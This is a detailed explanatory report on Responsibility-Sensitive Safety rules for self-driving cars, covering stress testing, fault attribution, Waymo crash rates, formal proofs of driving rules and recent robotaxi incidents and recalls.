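The researchers conclude that the system met its specification 72 percent of the time. The program was learning to make the system fail, so this figure doesn't estimate how safe the system would be on a road. Under the quarter threshold, which they call arbitrary, a 50-step run that is safe for 40 steps and then ends in a collision would pass, because 80 percent of its steps are safe. The score also treats every unsafe distance as an improper response, so a car that brakes correctly for somebody who steps out can score as badly as one that doesn't brake at all.

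### Searching for crashes that are the car's fault

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search a simulator for the most likely ways a system can fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the search often returns failures the car could not have prevented. Engineers can't learn much about a car from these failures. In one experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, pedestrians caused all 25 failures the search returned, for example by walking up to a car that had already stopped.

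A separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian used RSS to steer the search towards the car's own mistakes. The search controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The car followed a standard formula for staying in lane and keeping its distance. A collision counted as a success for the search only if the car had responded improperly for more than a chosen share of the time steps.

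Corso and colleagues drew 1,000 runs from the trained search and kept those that ended in a collision. When the search did not use RSS, the car was not at fault in the most common kind of crash. When the search used RSS, the car responded improperly at some point in every crash, and for more than 25 percent of the time steps in most crashes. In their example from the search without RSS, a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car. In the example from the search with RSS, sensor errors keep the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly in front of it.

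The search found more improper responses, as expected, since it was rewarded for finding them. Engineers can use these crashes to identify something to fix, in this case the car's sensitivity to sensor errors. The researchers set the response time to zero because their simulated car had no delay, and they warn that the parameter values affect which failures the search finds. A developer who chose lenient values would find fewer crashes to fix.

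### The careful and competent driver

Regulators use a different test for which crashes a car should have avoided. UN Regulation 157 sets international requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* that the regulation compares such a system with a "careful and competent driver". An engineer applies this standard to a crash by replaying the encounter with a model of that driver in control. If the model avoids the crash, the system should have too.

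Engineers have written several versions of this driver. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's version represents a careful human driver. Another, the fuzzy safety model, brakes harder as the situation gets worse, instead of switching between "safe" and "unsafe". It reacts after 0.75 seconds, brakes at up to 4 m/s² in ordinary cases and 6 m/s² when a collision is close, and assumes the other car can brake at 7 m/s².

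The fuzzy model's distance formula closely resembles the RSS formula but omits the acceleration during the response time. The table compares the two formulas with both cars at 30 m/s.

| Gap | Braking that RSS requires | Braking by the fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| 72 m | None | 0.3 m/s² |
| 60 m | At least 4 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | At least 4 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 35 m | At least 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |

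The fuzzy model starts braking slightly earlier than RSS requires and brakes much more gently. This is closer to how people drive and avoids some of the harsh braking that a safety layer can cause.

A larger difference is that RSS assigns duties to each party, while the reference-driver test checks only whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash. In the first cut-in recording, the following car is not at fault under the four RSS steps but fails the reference-driver test. The fuzzy model, put in that car's place, would match the merging car's speed in under three seconds with more than 20 metres to spare. The test's verdict on the following car seems better, although the test doesn't establish whether the merging driver was also to blame.

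### How often the models agree

In May 2026, Xiao and colleagues compared three reference models on 408 simulated crashes based on recorded traffic in Boston and Singapore. A learned program controlled one car and tried to make the tested car crash. The researchers then replayed each crash with both cars on their original paths, but with a reference model controlling the tested car's braking. If that braking avoided the collision, they attributed the crash to the tested car.

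They repeated the experiment with recordings from Chinese motorways and a German roundabout.

| Traffic recordings | Fuzzy safety model | Japanese careful driver | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and Singapore streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Chinese motorways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

All three models attributed 73.8 percent of the 408 crashes in the main set to the tested car. In another 2.2 percent, none of the models attributed the crash to the tested car. In the remaining 24 percent, about 98 crashes, the verdict depended on which model the researchers chose.

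The RSS column gives the share of crashes that a car braking according to RSS would have avoided, not the share that the RSS fault procedure would blame on the tested car. After an unsafe cut-in, for example, the tested car might have been able to brake in time even though RSS put the duty to respond on the other driver.

RSS was sometimes less strict than the Japanese driver model. On crashes from a simpler, rule-based attacker that often moved in physically implausible ways, RSS attributed only 15.0 percent to the tested car, compared with 36.4 percent for the Japanese driver model. The paper gives the fuzzy model's settings in full but not those for RSS, so it is unclear how much the RSS figures depend on the parameter values.

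The percentages also don't apply to ordinary traffic, because the attacking program was designed to produce crashes that the tested car should have avoided. Xiao and colleagues note that their reference models can only brake, which may explain the lower figures at the roundabout, where steering matters more. They tested no encounters with pedestrians or cyclists. They recommend publishing the disagreements between models, which seems right, because a company that could choose its model after a crash could pick one under which it was not at fault.

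### RSS fault and legal fault

Mobileye has presented RSS as a way "to clarify liability" after collisions between autonomous vehicles and human drivers, and hoped it would help create a formal "seal of safety". No court or regulator appears to have adopted RSS as its test of fault. Regulation 157 relies on the standard of a careful and competent driver, and IEEE 2846 doesn't prescribe a formula.

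In many places, a court in a negligence case can divide the damages according to each party's share of the fault. Under RSS, both parties can be responsible, but RSS has no way to divide the responsibility between them, for example 80 to 20.

A claim against a manufacturer may instead fall under product liability. A court may then ask whether the car was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a different design would have been safer at a reasonable cost. A car could comply with RSS and still fail either test. If the following car in the first cut-in recording were a robotaxi, an injured passenger could argue that a better-designed car would have braked gently and prevented the crash. The manufacturer could reply that the sideways rule did not require the car to brake, but that would be a weak defence.

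In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to show that the vehicle broke a driving rule. In the United States, federal guidance from 2016 left liability to the states. An early lawsuit against General Motors involved a self-driving Chevrolet that moved into a motorcyclist's lane and knocked the rider down. The case could have tested the standard of care for a lane change, but the rider and the company settled before trial.

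An RSS analysis could still be useful evidence because it can show when the danger began, how much room each party had and how hard each would have had to brake. The other side could dispute the parameter values, and this could change the outcome, as the 40-metre cut-in shows.

### What robotaxi crash rates show

A company can also compare how often its cars crash with how often people do, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo, which calls fault a legal determination, publishes such a comparison for its robotaxis. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The human crash rates come from police records for the same areas, and Waymo adjusts them for where in each city its cars drive.

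| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the general picture. Researchers examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles and had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS also found 81 percent fewer injury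 crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample there was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

Some of the reduction in injuries may come from empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, fell by about as much as injuries. This is a good answer for the overall result, though the exact percentage reduction in injuries may still be somewhat too high. The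 comparison also leaves out motorways, and the cities involved get little snow.

#### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately. The 95 percent reduction in the category "serious injury or death" includes them, but the result for deaths alone could be different. A fleet with the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles would be expected to have about three deaths over 271 million miles, with about a 4 percent chance of none. The national rate is only a rough guide, because it includes rural roads and motorways.

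Waymo ran its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the crashes all began with human mistakes, so the test could not reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only the software would cause.

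#### The 2017 claim about mileage

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars," the 2017 paper that introduced RSS, argued that test-driving could not practically prove a car safe. It estimated that showing a car matches human drivers on fatal crashes would take 30 million miles, and showing it is a thousand times safer would take 30 billion. Waymo has now driven nine times the first distance but less than 1 percent of the second. At 10 million miles a week, the rest would take about 57 years.

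The claim therefore still holds for the thousandfold target, but not for the more common crashes that injure people. At the rates in the table, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes in 10 million miles and Waymo's cars about 7. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and a fleet that drives millions of miles a week can drive that far within weeks.

This also weakens the 2017 objection that every software change restarts the count of miles. Waymo's published rates are averages across all its software versions, so a recent fault might not show up in them. But if one version drives 10 million miles, its injury-crash rate can be compared with the human rate on its own, though the objection still holds for deaths.

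Mileage evidence of this kind is available only after the cars are on the road without drivers. Waymo uses it to check earlier decisions. Before releasing a new version, the company relies on other tests and a safety case, which is a written, structured argument supported by evidence. RSS can contribute at this stage because engineers can check compliance in simulation and test drives before anyone has been hurt.

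Once a fleet has driven enough miles, its crash rate is better evidence of overall safety than its compliance with RSS. The crash rate includes the effects of missed objects, bad parameter values, other people's mistakes and situations nobody wrote a rule for.

Waymo's rear-end crashes show why an investigator would still want both. Its cars had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, 48 percent fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers, whereas the reduction at junctions was 96 percent. The published counts don't separate crashes in which a robotaxi hit the car ahead from those in which it was hit from behind. With the recordings, an investigator could use RSS to find out which driver had failed to keep a safe distance. If it was usually the driver behind the robotaxi, the robotaxis would not be at fault under RSS in most of these crashes, but engineers would still have to find out whether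 the cars were braking in ways that people did not expect.

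## Writing and proving a rule for a new scenario

Sometimes a crash or a test drive reveals a situation that none of the existing rules covers. If the developer wants a guarantee for it, somebody has to write a new rule and prove it. Hasuo's account of RSS implies six steps:

1. Describe the scenario: the shape of the road, who is on it and where they are.
2. State what the other road users may do, based on the five principles.
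3. Write a condition that a computer can check from the present positions and speeds.
4. Write the proper response.
5. Prove that the response avoids a collision from every state that meets the condition.
6. Show that the response itself respects the five principles.

The sixth step is short when one car follows another. The safety proof shows that the ego vehicle neither hits the car in front nor misses a chance to avoid a crash. The other three principles don't apply, because a single lane in clear view has no cut-ins, questions of priority or hidden road users.

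Engineers may have to go back and forth between the steps. Kobayashi and colleagues attempted the proof to see which condition it needed, and used that condition to work out when their safety layer must take over.

### An emergency stop across two lanes

*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022) extends RSS to rules that guarantee a car reaches a goal and avoids collisions. Its main example is an emergency pull-over, which a car needs if it lets its driver look away from the road and the driver then fails to take over.

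The road has three lanes, and the third is the shoulder. The ego vehicle starts in the first lane and must stop at a chosen place on the shoulder. Car A is in the middle lane, roughly alongside the ego vehicle, and car B is further ahead in that lane. Car C is ahead of the ego vehicle in the first lane.

The original rules keep the ego vehicle from hitting anyone, but they may also keep it in the first lane until it has passed the stopping place. Braking harder doesn't help, because a car that stops in the first lane hasn't pulled over. The ego vehicle needs a plan for either getting past car A or letting car A go by.

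The plan depends on stronger assumptions about other drivers than the original rules make. *Formal Verification of Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the other cars stay in their lanes and hold constant speeds between a known minimum and maximum. The only exception is that a car too close to the vehicle in front brakes until the gap is safe again. Without such assumptions, the other cars could block the ego vehicle's way, and no rule could guarantee that it reaches the shoulder.

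#### Working backwards from the shoulder

The researchers divide the manoeuvre into four parts: preparing to merge, moving to the middle lane, moving to the shoulder, and stopping. Each part has its own goal, response and safety limits. They derive the conditions backwards, because each part must end in a state from which the next can begin.

In this example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 14 m/s and the other cars at 10 m/s. Car A's rear bumper is 2 metres behind the ego vehicle's front bumper, car B's is 30 metres ahead of it and car C's is 90 metres ahead. The starting positions come from a simulation in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, and the other values are illustrative.

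Suppose every car is 5 metres long, a lane change takes 3 seconds at a steady speed, and the braking and acceleration values are the same as in the earlier examples. Kobayashi and colleagues leave the response time out of the safe distance and allow for delays in the switching instead. The safe distance between two cars at 10 m/s is then 6.25 metres.

The table starts from the final stop and works back, for a car that merges between A and B.

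| Part of the manoeuvre | Road it uses | What must be true when it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12.5 m | The car is on the shoulder with at least 12.5 m left |
| Move to the shoulder | 30 m | At least 42.5 m left, and a safe gap behind B |
| Move to the middle lane | 30 m | At least 72.5 m left, and safe gaps to A, B and C |
| Get ready to merge | 46.6 m | At least 119.1 m left |

To get ready, the ego vehicle has to gain 14.25 metres on car A and then slow to 10 m/s. It can do this in 46.6 metres by accelerating for 1.5 seconds and then braking for 1.7. If it holds 14 m/s for 3.1 seconds before braking, it uses 54.9 metres, so it needs 127.4 metres for the whole manoeuvre.

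The ego vehicle can also merge behind car A. It brakes to 6 m/s, waits until A's rear bumper is ahead of it, and changes lanes at that speed. The safe distance behind A is then zero, because A is 4 m/s faster. The whole manoeuvre takes about 64 metres.

The finished rule combines these alternatives. Its condition is that at least one of the sequences is still possible, and its response is to carry out one of the possible sequences. With 123 metres left, the ego vehicle can either accelerate and merge ahead of A or merge behind it, but with 100 metres left it can only merge behind A.

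In the full rule, Kobayashi and colleagues identify four ways to prepare to merge ahead of A. Requiring a safe gap in front of A also completes much of the sixth step, because it prevents the merge from being a reckless cut-in.

#### The logic that joins the parts

The researchers' program logic, which they call differential Floyd–Hoare logic, treats a manoeuvre as a computer program. It builds on a method from the 1960s for proving that programs do what their authors intended. A statement in the logic has the form

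{A} α {B} : S.

It means that if condition A is true when the car starts manoeuvre α, the manoeuvre will end, B will then be true, and the safety condition S will hold throughout. If one proof shows that α leads from A to B, and another shows that β leads from B to C, engineers can conclude that α followed by β leads from A to C. They can therefore prove the lane changes and the final stop separately and join the proofs.

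Ordinary programs change their values in steps, but a car's position changes continuously. Engineers can use the logic to reason about this motion more easily than by solving the equations of motion. For each stretch of motion, they supply a quantity that must not fall below zero and another that must reach zero by the end.

When the ego vehicle brakes behind another car, the gap minus the safe distance must not fall below zero. The ego vehicle's speed must reach zero, and it falls by b_min every second, so the braking provably ends. Engineers then only have to check how fast these quantities change, using algebra.

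#### What the simulations found

In *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, Hasuo compares three versions of a car in two simulated pull-overs. In one pull-over, the car with only the driving policy cut in dangerously. With the original RSS rule added, the car drove safely but never reached the shoulder. With the goal-aware rule, it braked, merged behind the other car and stopped where it should.

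In the other pull-over, the car reached the shoulder safely but slowly, both under the policy alone and with the original rule added. The goal-aware rule made it accelerate and merge in front. These demonstrations were selected, so they don't show how often each version succeeds.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* includes two runs, described earlier, in which another car braked during the merge and a simpler rule briefly took over. In the first, the stopping place was 180 metres away and car B braked at 3 m/s² for half a second, slowing from 10 to 8.5 m/s. The ego vehicle still merged ahead of car A. In the second, the stopping place was 120 metres away and car B braked for two seconds, slowing to 4 m/s, so the ego vehicle had to merge behind car A.

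The ego vehicle also reached the shoulder in every simulation where the other cars didn't brake. The paper doesn't give the number of simulations.

The car can follow the pull-over rule only while the other cars' acceleration is exactly zero. Real drivers' speeds and sensor readings always vary a little, so a car that applied this condition literally would almost never use the rule. A developer would have to allow some variation and prove the rule again with that allowance.

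### Swerving as well as braking

A new rule can also improve on an old one. RSS sets the minimum following distance by assuming that the ego vehicle can only brake. De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020), in *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how close it may follow if it can also swerve into a free lane or onto a free shoulder.

Swerving helps at high speed because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while the time needed to move sideways hardly changes. With the paper's limit of 2 m/s² on sideways acceleration, moving over by a full lane of 3.7 metres takes about 2.7 seconds. At 10 m/s the car covers 27 metres in that time, but it could stop in 12.5 metres by braking at 4 m/s². At 30 m/s it covers 82 metres while swerving, but would need 112.5 metres to stop. In practice the car needs less room to swerve, since it only has to clear the vehicle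 in front.

De Iaco and colleagues found that swerving allows a shorter gap at speeds above 8.1 m/s if the car brakes at 2 m/s², above 11.4 m/s if it brakes at 3 m/s², and above 14.6 m/s (53 km/h) if it brakes at 4 m/s². The gap shrank by up to 42 percent. These figures assume that all the cars travel at the same speed and respond within 0.1 seconds.

The original rule treats a car as a point that can move sideways freely. De Iaco and colleagues instead modelled a car that has to steer, as real cars do, and compared this model with a more detailed one that includes the tyres. Under the same comfort limits, the distances needed for a swerve in the two models differed by 0.7 to 7.7 percent.

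The proof covers straight roads. It requires that no driver brakes and swerves at the same time or returns to the old lane after committing to a new one, and that every car keeps the new following distance.

A driver whose car may swerve has to consider more of the road. If the car in front swerves, it may reveal another car braking ahead of it, so the safe gap depends on both vehicles. This rule would have required a longer gap in the earlier example, where a van swerved and revealed a broken-down lorry. But the ego vehicle needs to know the second vehicle's speed to apply the rule, and the van was hiding the lorry. The rule is also more complex than checking the ego vehicle against one other vehicle at a time.

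The printed formula for the following distance lists the gap for braking behind a swerving car twice and leaves out the gap for swerving behind a braking car. The proof uses both gaps, so anyone who implements the rule should work from the proof.

The shorter gap is safe only while the neighbouring lane stays free. If another car draws alongside, the ego vehicle can no longer move into that lane and is too close to the car ahead to stop in time. It would have to widen the gap before the other car arrived. On a busy motorway, where shorter gaps would be most useful, the next lane is rarely free for long.

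### What a rule costs

According to the National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), the goal-aware workflow and its software make it possible to develop a rule for a complex scenario in "only a few weeks". This is the developers' own estimate, and it doesn't include the much longer time needed to build the method itself. The paper that introduced the method has 15 authors and is 33 pages long.

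A few weeks is quick for one rule, but every scenario needs its own. At three weeks each, one team would need about two years to cover the 37 crash types on the US road-safety agency's list. Each type includes many road layouts and arrangements of vehicles, so the number of scenarios is far larger.

Hasuo calls that number "huge" but doesn't say how many scenarios already have proved rules. The published proofs cover a few, including following in a lane, meeting an oncoming car, swerving and pulling over. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) adds a proof for junctions.

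Different tools help with different steps:

| Work | Tool | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving the pull-over rule | Mathematica, a program for algebra | Divide up the manoeuvre and choose the responses |
| Proving that a safety layer applies the rule correctly | Event-B, a method for building a model in stages | Guide every proof by hand |
| Finding the condition for a junction rule | The search algorithm in the 2023 junction paper | Describe the junction and the control strategy |

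Kobayashi and colleagues used Event-B to prove the last two parts of the pull-over. They began with a model that covered only the car's position and speed, then added the switching between controllers, and finally the braking. This kept each proof manageable. Event-B's software can complete many proofs automatically, but this automation worked poorly with real numbers, which any model of a moving car needs.

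Eberhart and colleagues say that deriving rules by hand becomes infeasible when a scenario involves several other vehicles and constraints. AI systems have become much better at writing computer-checked proofs since these projects, so the proofs themselves should now take less time.

If a language model drafted a rule on the assumption that cars in the next lane never brake, the rule might be useless even if its proof were correct. People who know how traffic behaves would still have to review the scenario, the assumptions and the response.

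### Do proved rules add up?

Hasuo gives two reasons for writing rules even though nobody can finish the list. First, a safety layer can use an incomplete set, which still protects the car in the scenarios the rules cover. Second, a proved rule remains valid, so any manufacturer can use it for decades and the set only grows. Hasuo calls the rules "common assets of humankind".

Publishing the rules with their proofs would make them more useful, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. A regulator or a rival company could check a rule without repeating the work, which is a good reason to build a shared library of theorems. There is less reason to expect each new theorem to make cars safer, because a car also has to apply the right rule at the right moment.

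#### When an assumption is wrong

Somebody has to keep checking the assumptions of each rule in the library against real traffic. A theorem that assumes cars brake at no more than 8 m/s² will still be true in fifty years, but it will no longer protect the driver behind if most cars can brake at 10 m/s² by then.

An assumption can also be wrong from the start and easy to overlook. Kobayashi and colleagues' model gives every lane change the same duration, whatever the car's speed. Their condition for moving to the shoulder requires a safe gap to the car ahead and enough road to stop (12.5 metres at 10 m/s).

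Suppose the lane change takes 3 seconds and the car begins it exactly 12.5 metres before the stopping place. It has to brake at once and comes to rest after 2.5 seconds, with part of the car still in the middle lane. It would have needed 17.5 metres to finish the lane change. The printed condition allows this, and a reader who checked only the algebra would be unlikely to notice.

#### When rules overlap

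Hasuo counts a car as complying with a list of rules if, at each moment, at least one rule's condition is true or the car is carrying out a response it began while that rule's condition was true. Each added rule therefore gives the car another way to comply.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, 80 metres behind another car at the same speed. It meets the single-lane condition, which requires a gap of 69.9 metres. Meanwhile, a car in the next lane is drifting into the ego vehicle's side. By Hasuo's definition, it still complies because one condition is true.

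By Hasuo's theorem, a complying car has no collisions if each rule prevents every collision. The single-lane rule does so only when nobody is on the road except the two cars it covers. Each rule's condition therefore has to include a check that the scenario applies. RSS's original method avoids this problem by checking every road user separately and obeying the strictest limit.

The responses that different rules require can also conflict. The pull-over rule may require the ego vehicle to accelerate past car A when the single-lane rule requires it to brake for car C. The researchers resolved this by giving the collision-avoidance rule priority and proving that the combination is safe. In a larger library, the work of checking combinations can grow faster than the number of rules, since ten rules form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Many pairs will never apply at the same time, but engineers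 still have to establish which ones do.

#### When the car picks the wrong scenario

A rule can also fail because the scene includes a road user its author left out. In the pull-over, the merge behind car A assumes that nobody is following A. Suppose a fourth car is 10 metres behind A, also at 10 m/s, and the ego vehicle slows to 6 m/s and moves into that space. The ego vehicle is 5 metres long, so it leaves the fourth car a gap of at most 5 metres. That car needs more than 10 metres to brake safely, so the ego vehicle has made a reckless cut-in even though the rule's proof is correct.

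Precise descriptions of scenarios make such mistakes easier to find. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Mansion and colleagues used the RSS safe distance to write the hazardous scenarios in an international standard as formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. A computer can use such a formula to check whether a recorded drive contained the scenario.

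A precise formula can still fail to capture the intended meaning. The National Institute of Informatics (2024) reports that the researchers used an interactive tool while writing their formulas to check that each one matched the standard's intended meaning. The same check would be useful for every scenario in a library of RSS rules.

Developers can also reduce the number of scenarios a car will meet. Hasuo distinguishes services on fixed routes, such as buses and deliveries, from cars that people buy and drive anywhere. A bus operator can study every junction on the route and write rules for the likely encounters. The maker of a private car can't do that for every road, but it can limit automated driving to certain conditions, such as motorways. In both cases a modest set of rules could cover most of what the car meets, and the operator would know in advance which rules should apply.

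## Situations that no written rule covers

Robotaxis drive all over a city and will meet some situations that are new to everybody. Extra miles remove these surprises only slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation, and a car meets each of them once in 100 million miles on average. After a fleet has driven 100 million miles, it will have met about 630 of them. With about 370 left at that point, it will meet a new one about every 270,000 miles. On real roads the list also grows, because shops sell new kinds of scooter and cities change their streets.

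Written rules can fail in these situations because they leave out a kind of object or road user, lack an exception, or guard only against collisions. They can also fail because the car applies a rule meant for a different scene. Recent American incidents involving robotaxis from Waymo and from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, include an example of each. The official records don't indicate that any of these cars ran RSS, so what RSS would have required is included only for comparison.

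### A flooded lane

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross but only slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled its software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, describes the same defect on faster roads in general and warns that a car could lose control in the water.

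RSS would not have required the car to stop for the flood, because its rules cover how a car behaves around other road users. Its proofs also assume that the tyres can deliver the braking rate b_min, which may not be possible in deep water.

A developer could add floods to the rules by treating deep water as a stationary obstacle. With the example values used so far, a car at 40 mph would have to start braking 48 metres before the water's edge. But the car would need to judge depth, or it would stop for every puddle. The new rule would not cover a fallen power cable or a hole in the road.

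### A school bus with its stop arm out

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, and stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm folds back. Waymo's cars had a rule for this and another against holding up priority vehicles, which included school buses.

In the software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025, the rule to stay stopped for a school bus conflicted with the rule to clear the way for priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, explains that the company had changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as being in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067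 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The rule about priority vehicles was already in the software before August. It lacked an exception, but that didn't matter until engineers changed the predictions. Someone who reviewed only the rules might well have missed the problem.

RSS has no rule about school bus stop arms. It treats the bus as a stationary vehicle, which a car may pass if it leaves enough room to the side. The only other limit is the test for hidden pedestrians described earlier, since the bus may be hiding children. Under that test, a car may pass 2 metres from the hidden spot at up to 10.7 km/h. In the first known incident, the Waymo car slowed to 5 mph (about 8 km/h) before proceeding. A car passing 2 metres from the hidden spot at that speed would satisfy RSS's test but still break the law. The stricter law makes sense because children who see the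 stop arm out may cross without looking.

In a similar case on Highway 280 in San Francisco in autumn 2026, a Waymo car tried to pass police patrol cars during a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that another driver filmed the attempt. RSS and the law ordinarily allow a car to overtake a slow vehicle, and the patrol cars' positions and speeds don't show that this is an exception.

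### Cars that stop and block the road

A car can also do harm without touching anyone. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority asked the state to reject Waymo's request for a commercial service throughout the city, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In its letter, the authority cited a series of emergency calls about driverless cars that had obstructed traffic or driven erratically.

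In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. The cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm this. Waymo later said that so many cars had sent requests at once that some had to wait for a reply.

A car can stand still in a junction indefinitely without breaking any RSS rule, even with a fire engine behind it. At a junction with no working lights or signs, every car could comply by waiting for the others, because RSS has no tie-breaker.

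### A pedestrian under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right, but it hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had written rules for what a car should do after a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the response depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car was to stay where it was in some cases and pull over out of traffic in many others. The rules included the right response, but the software recorded the impact as coming from the side, so the car followed the rule for a different kind of collision.

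Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the causes. According to Cruise, Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before that vehicle hit her. Exponent also found a mistake in the map, which did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that after the impact she was out of view of the car's lidar object-detection software.

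Under RSS, the car would probably not have been responsible for the first impact, since no driver has to expect a person to be thrown from the next lane, and the car braked. RSS would then have required the car to remain stopped, because the pedestrian was closer than any safe distance. But a safety layer can apply that rule only to road users the system is tracking. If the system had stopped tracking her when she went out of view, the layer would have approved the command to pull over.

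The pull-over rule was meant to limit both danger and disruption, but trying to avoid blocking the road led to a much worse harm. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a developer with a million miles of testing would have had at most about a 10 percent chance of seeing one.

#### Closed freeway lanes

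NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in spring 2026 in which Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs that closed a ramp. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that closed a lane, all on 18 May. Waymo said its software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The company updated its cars in June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

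It happened again that autumn, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, Paoletto reports. The incident caused no injuries or collisions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing this incident and the one at the traffic break. Days later, Waymo recalled its software again, Chen (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. A second recall covered junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

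RSS doesn't forbid a car from entering a closed lane. It would have limited the cars' speed once they could see a parked lorry or a worker ahead, and at 30 m/s it requires 126 metres to stop for something stationary. RSS takes its lanes and priorities from a map and signs. Under RSS, a driver on a fast road may assume that people on foot will keep out of the way. That assumption is reasonable on an open freeway, but workers in a closed lane have good reason to assume that no cars will come.

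### The dispute over provably safe cars

These incidents bear on an online argument from September 2024. David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, offered RSS as evidence that engineers can prove useful things about machines in the physical world. He proposed building the car in layers, starting with a small operating-system core that has been proved free of certain bugs. The sensors and other hardware have measured failure rates. RSS defines safe driving, and simple verified code keeps the neural network's commands within the RSS limits. The post originally claimed that if everyone else obeyed the rules, such cars "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect".

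Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, called this a total misrepresentation of RSS. Even with working sensors, a road could be more slippery than the car estimated, the software could misread the road layout, or an obstruction could force the car off the marked road for a few metres. Habryka accepted that the RSS paper contains valid proofs, but said they apply to an extremely simplified world. For Habryka, the central question was whether they carry over to real roads, and the post had not addressed it.

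Manheim replied that the post was about not causing accidents, changed "have" to "cause", and added exceptions for events such as pedestrians jumping out and meteor strikes. Manheim considered slippery roads a matter for ordinary engineering analysis, which already deals with failure rates. The critics seemed to want a system to count as safe only if no harm can happen around it, and Manheim objected that only a system powerful enough to control everybody else could meet that standard.

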